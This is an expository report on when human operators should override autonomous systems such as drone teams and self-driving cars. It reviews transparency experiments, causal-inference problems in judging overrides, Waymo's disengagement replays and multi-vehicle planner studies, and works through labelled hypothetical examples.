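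More recent experiments are less favourable on correct rejection. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) compared medium and high transparency in an uncrewed-vehicle task. With high transparency, participants accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice and did not trust the automation more. In the terms used for the drone, u fell but s stayed the same, which would mean fewer needless overrides and just as many missed ones.

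*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a related experiment in which high transparency also made participants better at telling right advice from wrong. They decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the automation more. Telling them whether the software was somewhat or highly confident in its advice did not make them more accurate. This result and Mercado's suggest that showing uncertainty may increase trust more than accuracy, although the two displays presented it differently.

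Transparency improves accuracy modestly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), the newest of these studies, took its planning estimate, a standardised difference in accuracy of 0.43, from the same researchers' earlier work. If individual gains follow a normal curve, about two people in three score higher with the more transparent display, and the rest do no better or do worse. Such differences are a reason to let operators choose how much they see, which is the idea behind the 2025 study. In its first experiment, 73 undergraduates had to pick the better of two vehicles in each of 150 missions.

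### Twenty-four Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, tested transparency on 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on target with a joystick, and balancing fuel between tanks. The software could take over any of the tasks and performed them about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

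The software estimated the aviator's workload from the demands of the tasks. When the estimate became too high, the software selected a task to automate, and when the estimate became too low, it selected one to give back. With voluntary handoff, the software suggested the change by altering the colour of a switch on the screen, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the software made the change itself and the aviator could not reverse it. Forced handoff is therefore stricter than control by exception, which allows an override.

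In half of the sessions, aviators also had a transparent display, an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the switching thresholds and gave them some influence over how the software made its choices. In the opaque sessions they had only the switches. Every aviator completed a 10-minute session in each of the four combinations.

| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
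|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Communications task | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

To measure comprehension, the researchers froze the simulation and asked aviators questions such as which tasks had been automatic in the previous round, which is close to a test for mode confusion. Aviators did better on these questions, and much better on the communications task, when they had chosen the handoffs themselves.

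The effect of handoff on trust is less certain. Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoff increased trust, but the aviators' questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly. The conclusion rests mainly on where the aviators looked. Under forced handoff, they spent more time watching the fuel task while the software was running it. That might reflect distrust, but it might also be a sensible response to software that could hand the task back at any moment.

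The researchers also conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced awareness of the situation, and they recommend opaque displays for normal operations. Their averages do not support these conclusions well. Workload ratings were almost the same in all four conditions. The claim of higher workload comes from a combined measure in which the researchers reversed the performance scores, so that poor performance counted as high workload. Multitasking efficiency, which the table shows with the reversal undone, was higher with the transparent display, and so was projection, the ability to anticipate what would happen next. Only comprehension was lower, mostly under forced handoff.

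Unless the published averages contain an error, the study gives no good reason to prefer opaque displays. It is also a limited test of explanations. The panel explained why the software switched tasks, but a pilot usually needs to know why a drone has turned or chosen a target. One projection question was how long it would be until the next workload prompt, which is very different from predicting a drone's route. The researchers did not measure whether aviators were right to decline a suggestion, so the results cannot show which display or handoff leads to better overrides.

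### Explanations that persuade too well

A plausible explanation may also persuade an operator to accept a mistake. Suppose the drone in the valley leaves its route and reports a military radar, but the radar is really a weather radar. The report makes the detour look reasonable to an operator who might otherwise have ordered the drone back to its route.

Suppose, continuing with the earlier figures, that explanations reduce the share of right decisions that surprise the operator from 5 to 1 percent, and the share of wrong decisions that do so from 50 to 30 percent. Over 1,000 decisions, needless overrides fall from 49 to about 10, while missed overrides rise from 10 to 14. The explanations are worth having only if a missed override does less than about 10 times as much harm as a needless one. That may well be true for a reconnaissance route, but it probably isn't for a strike on the wrong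 vehicle.

The experiments do not show that this happens regularly. Gegoff and colleagues found no fall in correct rejection, and other researchers found a rise. But Bhaskara describes two experiments by Wright and colleagues in which additional information made operators perform worse. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. The operators responded faster and detected more problems when the display showed the automation's activity beside each piece of equipment. But they detected fewer problems and checked the plant less when separate screens showed the activities of an automated system that ran the whole plant.

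This may be because the separate screens drew attention away from the plant, while the markings beside the equipment helped operators examine it. The automation also differed between these experiments, so the display may not fully explain the result. Still, the result gives designers a reason to put explanations where the operator is already looking. For the drone, that would mean marking the suspected radar on the map.

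A more practical objection is that explanations take time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 30-word explanation takes seven and a half seconds. A pilot answering proposals from four drones might have no longer than that for each one. Experiments differ on whether more transparency slows people down. Mercado's participants were no slower with it, Gegoff's were faster, and those in another multi-vehicle experiment, described by van de Merwe and colleagues, took longer to respond. Gegoff and colleagues think their display saved time because it used icons and graphics where earlier ones had used text. A radar symbol with a circle for its range, for example, would take much less time to read than a sentence about it.

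The operator can also check whether the symbol is right. An operator who knows that there is a weather station on that hill can reject the detour, which would be much harder if the display showed only "avoiding threat". Bhaskara gives a similar example of a robot that combines satellite images with ground sensor readings. An operator who knows that the robot uses ground sensors can take over when someone has tampered with them.

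A drone's explanations help most when the operator has information that the drone lacks, and least when everything on the display comes from the sensor that has failed. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals, the display may show it exactly on its planned route, with a sensible reason for every turn. To notice the error, the operator would need a separate source for the drone's position, such as a ground radar or a landmark in the video.

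## How to tell whether an override helped

The effect of an override is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome if the system had continued. Only one of those outcomes happens, so a good result does not show that the override helped. Suppose the helicopter operator orders the drone back onto its straight route, and it photographs the bridge and comes home undamaged. The detour behind the ridge might have produced the same photographs ten minutes later and at less risk.

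### Two outcomes, one of them unobserved

For a single moment i in a single mission, the effect is

effectᵢ = Yᵢ(override) − Yᵢ(continue)

where Y is the outcome that matters. If Y is 1 when the team loses the drone and 0 when the drone returns, an effect of −1 means that the override saved it, and 0 means that it made no difference. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the general form of this definition. He calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same case the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

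Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative. Ordering the drone back may be better than letting it continue but worse than telling it to circle while the operator checks the map. The effect also depends on when the analyst measures the outcome. If a takeover avoids a hillside but uses up the fuel for the trip home, it will look good after one minute but not after an hour.

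An override can be correct without changing the outcome. It is correct to stop a drone from following a decoy towards an air-defence battery, but if the battery had run out of missiles, the drone would have survived anyway.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both need assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were without the treatment. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The other is to estimate an average effect over many cases, some with the treatment and some without, instead of the effect in a single case.

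### Why mission records mislead

Operators tend to step in when a mission already looks bad, so comparing missions that had an override with missions that had none does not give the average effect of an override. In the made-up figures below, an override halves the risk of losing the drone in every kind of mission.

| | Routine missions | Dangerous missions | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
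| Number with an override | 40 | 150 | 190 |
| Drones lost, with an override | 1% | 20% | 16% |
| Drones lost, without one | 2% | 40% | 4% |

In the last column, losses are about four times as common with an override, but this doesn't show that overriding makes a loss more likely, because most of the overrides took place in missions that were already dangerous.

Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment also affects how the patient does. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) measured how badly it can distort results by simulating patients on ventilators and a treatment that cut the odds of death to 0.6 times their previous value. When high-risk patients were twice as likely as low-risk ones to get the treatment, a plain comparison gave an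 average odds ratio of 1.0, as if the treatment did nothing. When they were more than five times as likely to get it, the ratio was 1.6, as if the treatment raised the odds of death.

Analysts can adjust for how sick each patient was, but only as well as they can measure it. Sjoding and colleagues tried a severity score that, given one patient who died and one who survived, rated the one who died as higher risk 70 percent of the time. Even after adjusting for this score, about half of the simulated studies with 1,000 patients found that a harmless treatment did significant harm, and nearly 90 percent did so when doctors strongly favoured treating the sickest patients. Larger studies made this error more often because they estimated the same biased effect more precisely.

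To adjust a comparison of drone missions in the same way, an analyst would need to know how dangerous each situation looked to the operator at the time. A log may contain the route, speed and fuel, but not the radio call that made the operator suspicious. Nobody can control statistically for factors they don't know about (Catalog of Bias, *Confounding by indication*).

Comparing outcomes with and without an override can also overstate the benefit of overriding. Busy operators miss problems, so they may not intervene at the worst moments of a mission. Overrides would then be more common in calm conditions, which would make them look more useful than they are. An analyst therefore cannot correct the comparison by assuming that it always understates the benefit.

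### Random permission to override

Researchers can remove this bias by randomly choosing the missions in which the operator may override. The two groups of missions will then be about equally dangerous on average, including in ways nobody recorded.

In the made-up missions above, operators with permission would lose about 66 drones per 1,000 missions, and operators without it would lose 96. Permission therefore saves about 30 drones. Since operators with permission override in 190 of the missions, the average effect of an override is

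(66 − 96) / 190 ≈ −0.16

or one drone saved for every six overrides. This calculation assumes that permission affects the result only through the overrides themselves. That may not hold. An operator who cannot intervene may stop watching the drone and have more attention for flying the helicopter. The result is also an average, so it cannot show which of the 190 overrides saved a drone.

Companies have run field experiments on overrides in settings where mistakes cost money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) describes one in which a seller of car parts tested how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected profit. Armed forces could run similar experiments in a simulator or on the routes of unarmed reconnaissance drones, but they could hardly forbid randomly chosen operators to stop an armed drone.

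Where a person must keep the final decision, researchers can randomise whether that person receives the software's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes this for high-stakes decisions. A human decides every case, but only some cases, chosen at random, come with an AI recommendation. Comparing the two groups shows whether the advice improved the decisions, but does not directly show whether rejecting it did.

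The same work also covers decisions that prevent anyone from observing an outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. Similarly, when an operator vetoes an autonomous system's action, people often don't find out what the action would have led to.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges' overrides of an algorithm helped in American bail decisions. They used quasi-experimental methods, which look for situations that come close to random assignment. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react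 less to striking events. Bail decisions are very different from flying drones, but the variation among judges suggests that average results alone are not enough to assess overrides. A squadron that found overriding harmful on average might ban it, and so lose the helpful overrides of a few operators.

### Tasks with a known right answer

In a laboratory, researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty by building the system's mistake into the task. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which researchers programmed a partly automated car to head, without warning, toward a motorcycle that it would hit unless the driver intervened in time. The researchers therefore knew what would happen if the driver left the system in control.

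But every automated drive in that experiment contained the failure, so the design is much better at measuring missed overrides than needless ones. A driver who took over at every motorcycle would have done well. To measure both kinds of error, a task also needs moments that look alarming but that the car is handling correctly.

How researchers score the task also matters. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a simulated drone and chose among actions. Accuracy was the share of choices after which the drone did not crash. This measure works well if the simulation fixes in advance which actions are safe, but if luck also plays a part, a bad choice can count as accurate.

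Experiments in which the correct decision is known in advance are less realistic than actual operations. Researchers usually need many failures to get enough data from a short session, and people who see frequent failures become more suspicious of the system. An operator who catches 80 percent of errors when one decision in five is wrong might catch a much smaller share when one in a thousand is wrong. A scenario can also contain only the failures that its designers thought of.

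### Waymo's replays

An analyst can also take a real override and simulate what the system would have done without it. The best-documented case comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove themselves around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained safety driver at the wheel, and 65,000 miles they drove with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

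Waymo used a simulator to replay disengagements, its term for moments when a safety driver switched off automated driving. It gave the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and ran the software version the car had used that day. It then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.

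Waymo did not immediately count an overlap as a contact, because other road users might have reacted differently if the car had behaved differently. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the driver behind never brakes. If the replay slows the Waymo car but leaves the following car on its recorded path, the two will collide, although a real driver would probably have braked. When Waymo found an overlap, it therefore replaced the other road user's recorded movements with those from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

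Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users, and simulated replays produced another 27 that the safety drivers had apparently prevented. In two of the actual contacts, the replay showed that the result would have been moderately worse without the driver's takeover. Waymo counted these two as simulated contacts, so its published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated. It expected 16 of the 29 to injure nobody and five to set off an airbag. It classed none of the 47 events as likely to cause severe injuries.

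More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the safety drivers' overrides were needless. Waymo counts every time automated driving ends, for any reason. The 27 contacts make up less than 0.1 percent of the total, so there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, and only a tiny fraction of them had anything to do with safety. An override can also be useful without preventing a contact, for instance if the car has stopped for no reason in a busy street.

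An earlier count shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Fortune (2016) reported that Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, had replayed 69 occasions on which its test drivers took control for safety reasons. The simulated car made contact with something in 13 of these, or 19 percent. Most of the gap between 19 percent and less than 0.1 percent probably comes from counting only takeovers made for safety, though the software and the roads also differed.

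The net effect of the takeovers is the 27 contacts they prevented minus any they caused, where the safety driver hit something that the software would have avoided. Waymo's table of results does not separate contacts caused by takeovers from the other actual contacts.

A prevented contact does not always mean that the software had made a mistake. In one simulated replay, the Waymo car met a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane at night, braked and stopped, and the other vehicle still hit it at 29 miles per hour. The safety driver's takeover may have had a large effect there, even if most people would say that the software did nothing wrong. Nearly all the contacts, real and simulated, involved an error or a traffic violation by someone else.

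### What a replay has to assume

The wrong-way collision depends on an assumption about the other driver. Waymo's researchers thought the driver was probably impaired or very tired, so they kept the driver's vehicle on its recorded path in the replay. If that vehicle had swerved at the last moment, the safety driver's takeover would have prevented nothing. In another replay, a driver cut in and braked hard, and the Waymo car touched the vehicle at one mile per hour. If that driver had braked slightly less hard, the contact would not have been counted.

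Waymo's models of other people gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how fast they react. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might never have happened, and that some harmless replays might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been looking at a phone. Waymo also tests its cars on closed courses to check the simulator's assumptions, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Those tests can confirm how the company's own car brakes, but they provide much less evidence about how other drivers behave in traffic.

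The settings of such a model can largely decide the result. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), researchers copied a simulated traffic scene at a chosen moment and made the leading car brake in the copy, to see whether the car behind would hit it. A pilot with the standard settings for the following driver produced no collisions, because that driver always kept a very large gap. The researchers had to vary the drivers from timid to aggressive to get realistic results. If Waymo had used a model as cautious as the standard one, its safety drivers would have seemed to prevent fewer collisions.

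One improvement is to run each replay many times with different reactions and report a probability. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for investigating accidents in teams of autonomous systems, does this from a saved state and adds a confidence interval. If 30 of 100 replays end in a collision, the estimated risk is 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 21 to 39 percent. Four times as many replays would halve the width of that interval. The interval covers only chance variation between runs, so more replays would not correct the error from a driver model that brakes too well.

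Overrides are also harder to judge in teams of several drones, because the effect of correcting one drone can depend on whether the operator also corrects the others. Suppose two drones both mistake a lorry for a missile launcher, and one report is enough to trigger a strike. In a replay, correcting either drone alone doesn't prevent the strike, but correcting both does. *AUDITA* therefore tests combinations of changes, and in a case like this it gives each error a score of one half.

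Replaying military overrides would be harder than replaying Waymo's. A disengagement on the road usually needs only a few seconds of simulation, whereas a new route for a drone may need many minutes. The recorded video can't show what the drone would have seen on a route it didn't fly. An enemy may also react to the drone in ways that no model of ordinary behaviour covers. Replay should therefore work best for short events, such as a takeover to avoid another aircraft, and worst for a vetoed strike, where the main question is what the target was.

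### When overriding pays

Even if every outcome is known, someone has to weigh the errors that operators stop against the good decisions they spoil. The operator in the earlier example faces 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. The example assumes for now that every correct override repairs the error and every needless one causes a bad result.

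| Bad results per 1,000 decisions | Operator never overrides | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left standing | 50 | 10 |
| Results of needless overrides | 0 | 95 |
| Total | 50 | 105 |

Overriding more than doubles the number of bad results, but the two kinds of bad result may not be equally serious. If an error left standing costs M and a needless override costs N, overriding saves 40M and costs 95N, so it pays when

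M / N > 95 / 40 ≈ 2.4

A needless override of a reconnaissance route may waste a few minutes, while a missed error may lead to the loss of the drone, so the missed error could easily do 100 times as much harm. If the needless override stops the drone from finding a launcher that later fires on friendly troops, the override could do more harm than the missed error, and the team would do better not to override the system.

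*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same kind of expected-value reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure. The choice depends on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how good or bad each outcome is, and how common failures are. The frequency of failures matters a great deal here. If better software cut the errors from 50 to 10 and the operator's habits stayed the same, the operator would make eight correct overrides and 99 needless ones, and the break-even ratio would rise from 2.4 to 12.4.

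Operators don't always have a better answer, though. If the operator's substitute is right only three times in four, the 40 correct overrides repair 30 errors, the total number of bad results rises to 115, and the break-even ratio becomes 95/30, or about 3.2. If a failed substitute also does twice as much harm as the original error, the ratio is 4.75. If the substitute is right only half the time and does twice as much harm when it fails, correct overrides don't reduce harm on average. This risk is greater in takeovers than in vetoes, which need no replacement plan.

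It is probably too harsh to assume that every needless override causes a bad result, because the operator's route is often also a good one. If only one needless override in five causes a bad result, there are 19 such results instead of 95. Even if the operator's substitutes repair only three errors in four, the total is then 39, fewer than the 50 the system would produce alone. Whether this operator helps the team therefore depends on how often the substitutes work, which a count of correct and needless overrides doesn't measure.

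### Sound decisions and good results

An operator can make a sound decision that turns out badly. Suppose a drone proposes to attack a vehicle, and the operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it belongs to civilians. If a wrong strike is five times as bad as letting a real target go, the operator should veto any strike with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Vetoing this strike is therefore sound, although four out of five vetoes like it will spare a real target. A reviewer who judged the vetoes only by what the vehicles turned out to be would wrongly conclude that the operator had poor judgment.

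People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. In five studies reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles and rated the quality of the thinking behind them. They gave higher ratings when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person who decided. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of these studies with 692 online participants instead of the original 20 and found the same bias.

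A squadron reviewing its overrides could score each decision separately from its effect. One reviewer would see only what the operator had at the time, including the display and the radio traffic, and judge whether the override was sound. Another would estimate its effect from later evidence or a replay. If an operator's overrides are mostly sound but do little good, the display may be leaving out something the operator needs. If they are unsound but have turned out well so far, the operator has probably been lucky and needs more training.

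## What experiments with uncrewed vehicles show

In the experiments closest to a real drone team, software plans the work of several vehicles, and one operator supervises them and overrides the software by changing the plan. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran several of these experiments on the same simulator. Operators who changed some of the plans helped the vehicles find more targets but did not improve every part of the mission, and frequent replanning tended to make the results worse.

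### One operator and four vehicles

In the OPS-USERS simulator, an operator commanded two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft, all uncrewed. Hidden targets moved around the map. When a vehicle found one, the operator classified it as hostile, friendly or unknown and gave it a priority. The vehicles tracked hostile targets until the operator approved a missile launch.

The operator decided which tasks went into the plan, and the vehicles divided them up by auction. Each vehicle bid the amount a task would add to its own schedule's score, and the highest bidder got the task. A central planner suggested new task lists, but the vehicles received a list only after the operator approved it. The researchers describe the operator as "on the loop", but approving task lists in this way is control by consent. If the operator ignored a suggestion, the vehicles kept working on the last approved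 plan.

Operators could override the software in two ways. They could open a screen comparing the current plan with the suggested one, drag extra tasks into the suggestion and see whether the vehicles could fit them in. They could also mark an area on the map if they disliked where the vehicles were searching, and the vehicles then had to rearrange their work to search it.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested how often the software should prompt the operator to consider a new plan. The prompt, a lit button and a sound, came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could usually produce a better plan every 10 seconds, so the researchers withheld the plans it produced between prompts. Each of the 31 participants had about half an hour of training and then did three 10-minute sessions, one at each interval.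 Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered overall system performance. The journal later printed a two-page *Erratum* to the paper, which is worth checking before reusing its figures.

### The nine who worked with the planner

Nine of the 31 participants consistently looked at new plans when the software prompted them. Cummings, Clare and Hart called them consenters, although these participants agreed only to when to replan and changed about 30 percent of the plans. The other 22 ignored the prompts some or most of the time and performed significantly worse. The researchers concluded that operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly made new plans of their own increased their workload and reduced the vehicles' performance.

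*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) assessed how much the nine had contributed by comparing them with a single operator who made no decisions about the plan in 27 sessions. This operator accepted every suggestion, usually within half a second, and never added a search area.

| Measure | The nine, compared with accepting every plan |
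|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every prompt rate, and up to 50% more |
| Time targets stayed tracked | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The operators probably helped with searching because the vehicles planned only a short distance ahead. The number of possible search paths grows exponentially with their length. If a vehicle can go in four directions at each waypoint, there are 256 paths with four waypoints but 65,536 with eight. The software planned only four waypoints ahead, so a vehicle could choose the best nearby route and never reach a more promising area on the other side of the map. An operator could see the whole map and send the vehicle there.

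Tracking had much less room for improvement, because the software already tracked targets 79 to 99 percent of the time. Destroying a target followed fixed rules. Once the operator classified it as hostile, the armed aircraft shadowed it and waited for permission to fire.

Area searched is a less reliable measure than it seems. The vehicles searched in their spare time, and new tracking or attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan. With prompts every 120 seconds, the vehicles had more spare time and searched more ground on their own, but some of that extra searching probably replaced other work.

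The improvement of up to 50 percent also applies only to the best third of the participants, a group of nine. The comparison leaves out the other 22, so it does not show whether a typical participant did better than the planner alone. The researchers also did not assign people to work with the planner. The nine played more video games than average, and people who are quick with such a screen might have found more targets anyway. Mission records are misleading because of a similar selection bias.

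The comparison also combines two kinds of override. The nine operators changed suggested plans and added search areas, while the other operator did neither, so the gain could come mostly from the added search areas. Nobody scored each change as correct or needless, so the nine may have made many poor changes and a few very good ones.

None of the nine had military experience, and the participants who did tended to view uncrewed vehicles negatively. If this view is common in the armed forces, military users may be less likely to work with the planner than the people who did best in the laboratory.

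### How often to replan

Frequent prompts can harm performance by taking up too much of the operator's time. If comparing two plans takes 15 seconds and other work fills 35 percent of the session, an operator who answers every prompt is busy 48 percent of the time when prompted every 120 seconds, 68 percent when prompted every 45 seconds and 85 percent every 30 seconds. Cummings, How and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance could drop significantly when operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Their nine best participants were busy 44 percent of the time on average, which may be one reason they coped well.

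In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators could use a dial to set the interval between prompts from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. The 29 participants were 18 to 31 years old, and about a third had some military experience. Each did three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

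Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. They changed the 120-second setting most often, and on average they shortened it, perhaps because they were bored. But the starting setting influenced them. The median of the operators' average prompt intervals was 30 seconds when the starting setting was 30, 45 when it was 45 and 93 when it was 120.

Operators found the fewest targets, and the vehicles spent the least time tracking targets, in sessions that started with prompts every 30 seconds. Operators destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that started with prompts every 45 seconds. They were about equally busy in all three conditions. In the earlier experiment, where operators could not change the prompt rate, frequent prompts had raised workload. Being able to change the rate seems to have helped operators control their workload, but it did not improve performance overall.

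The average time between operators' actual replans did not differ significantly between the three starting rates, and the average prompt interval did not correlate with performance. These results give little support to the idea that a fast start made operators replan too often. The alerts may have distracted operators even when they did not respond. Or the first few minutes may have mattered most, because vehicles can track a target for longer if they find it early. Whatever the reason, the default setting that designers choose may affect a mission even if operators can change it.

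Designers could also let operators change the planner's goals, for example by giving searching more weight than tracking. Operators may then not need to correct the same kind of plan repeatedly. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which this option improved operators' situational awareness, lowered their workload and gave them a better opinion of the planner.

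### Adjusting trust before the mission

The comparison between trust and self-confidence explains overriding less well when one operator supervises several vehicles. Operators of the pasteurisation plant could run it by hand, but as Clare points out, nobody can take full manual control of a team of vehicles. Trust can still affect when and how operators intervene.

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tried to change operators' trust in an automated planner before the missions by priming three groups with different expectations of it. Priming changed operators' trust both at the start and during the missions. People who often played computer games tended to trust the planner too much. Among them, those primed to trust it less achieved 10 percent better system performance than those primed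 to trust it more.

That figure compares people whose trust the researchers had raised with people whose trust they had lowered. Some of the difference may come from the harm of raising trust, so lowering a gamer's trust might improve performance by less than 10 percent compared with no priming. The result also applies to only one group of participants, and such results are more likely to arise by chance than results for all participants. This evidence does not justify telling all new drone operators to trust their software less, particularly since the experienced military participants in the first experiment already had negative attitudes.

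The result for gamers may be compatible with the 2010 experiment, in which people with video game experience worked more closely with the planner and did better. Gamers may be good at looking at plans when prompted but too ready to accept them. The nine best participants in the 2010 experiment looked at plans regularly and still changed almost a third of what they saw.

### Commands that come too early

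Even a correct command can do harm if it arrives while the vehicles are still carrying out an earlier one. This matters most for robot swarms, in which many simple robots follow local rules, such as moving closer to their neighbours, and settle into a pattern over time. Swarm researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where the operator gets a better result by waiting before giving the next command.

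In a hypothetical example, an operator wants 20 small drones to fly through a gap 100 metres wide. The drones start spread evenly across a line 400 metres wide and gather towards the middle, halving the line's width every 10 seconds. When the order to go forward arrives, they stop gathering and fly on parallel paths, so only those already in line with the gap get through.

| Order arrives after | Width of the line | Drones that get through |
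|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 400 metres | 5 |
| 10 seconds | 200 metres | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 100 metres | 20 |
| 30 seconds | 50 metres | 20 |

The best time to give the order is after 20 seconds. Giving it earlier loses drones, and giving it later only wastes time. The order is the same in every row, so a reviewer who looked only at the order could not explain why one attempt failed and another succeeded.

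Waiting also has a cost if the situation is urgent. If enemy fire destroys c drones per second while the swarm waits, an order after 20 seconds leaves 20 − 20c drones, compared with five for an immediate order. Waiting is better only if

20 − 20c > 5, or c < 0.75

If one drone is lost every second, the operator should send them through at once and accept losing 15, because none would be left after 20 seconds.

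A slow link makes the timing harder. With a delay of two seconds each way, the operator has to send the order at 18 seconds for it to arrive at the best moment, 20 seconds. At 18 seconds, the display shows the swarm as it was at 16 seconds, when the line was still about 132 metres wide. An operator who waits to see 100 metres on the screen sends the order at 22 seconds, and it arrives four seconds late. The operator therefore needs a prediction of how the swarm will look when the order arrives, as well as its current position.

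Operators may find it hard to wait, because a swarm that is still settling can look like one that has failed. After 10 seconds, half the drones are still outside the gap and flying across the direction the operator wants. A display showing the width of the line and when it would fit the gap would help more than one showing 20 separate positions.

If this effect works only by interrupting auctions, it probably explains little of the harm from frequent replanning in OPS-USERS. Four vehicles could divide up 10 tasks in less than a second, so a new plan rarely interrupted an auction. But travel takes longer. If a boat needs 60 seconds to reach a search area and a new plan sends it somewhere else every 30 seconds, it never arrives. The performance measures did not include wasted travel, so this is only a possible reason why less frequent replanning gave better results.

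### Workload after control changes hands

An override can take up the operator's attention even after it ends. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested this in three studies with 40 participants each. Participants used a NASA multitasking simulation, similar to the one used by the Army aviators, in which the system switched a task between manual and automatic control. Rowan measured workload with participants' own ratings and objective measures, and used the results to check computer models of the operator.

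Workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Automation that takes over a task from a busy operator may therefore give less relief at first than its designers expect. Rowan argues that designers should include this extra workload when they predict how an operator will cope.

The switches in these experiments were not overrides of a drone. An operator who decides to take over is less surprised by the change than one who has it made by software, which could reduce the extra workload. But the operator also has to notice the problem and decide what to do, which could increase it. The experiments show that a switch can have a lasting adverse effect, but they do not measure that effect for a pilot who takes over an aircraft.

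Taking over one vehicle may do the most harm to the pilot's supervision of the others. A pilot who spends 60 percent of the time on other work and takes over one drone for 20 seconds every two minutes is busy about 77 percent of the time, above the 70 percent at which performance may suffer. If the pilot remains slower to notice things after each takeover, they may fail to override a second drone when it has a problem. Researchers who measured only what happened to the first drone would count the takeover as a success.

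### Requested and unrequested takeovers

Driving simulators make it easier to separate overrides from takeovers that the system requests. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) had 72 volunteers each do four short drives and, after removing faulty sessions, used the results from 50 volunteers. In each drive, the car followed another vehicle at 35 to 38 miles per hour, then began to follow it too closely without any action by the driver. In two of the drives, the driver received a message to brake once the estimated time to a collision fell below five seconds. The car gave no warning in the other two.

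| Drive | Takeover after the time fell below five seconds | Average trust rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, light traffic | Requested | 4.96 |
| Warning, heavy traffic | Requested | 4.35 |
| No warning, light traffic | Override | 3.89 |
| No warning, heavy traffic | Override | 3.89 |

Drivers could take control at any time, so even in the drives with a warning, a takeover before the message appeared was also an override.

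Drivers gave higher trust ratings when the car warned them, and traffic affected the ratings less than the warning did. But each rating averages the answers to three questions: whether the system was trustworthy, whether the driver understood it, and whether the driver agreed with its decision. A warning could raise the average by making the car easier to understand, without making drivers more willing to rely on it.

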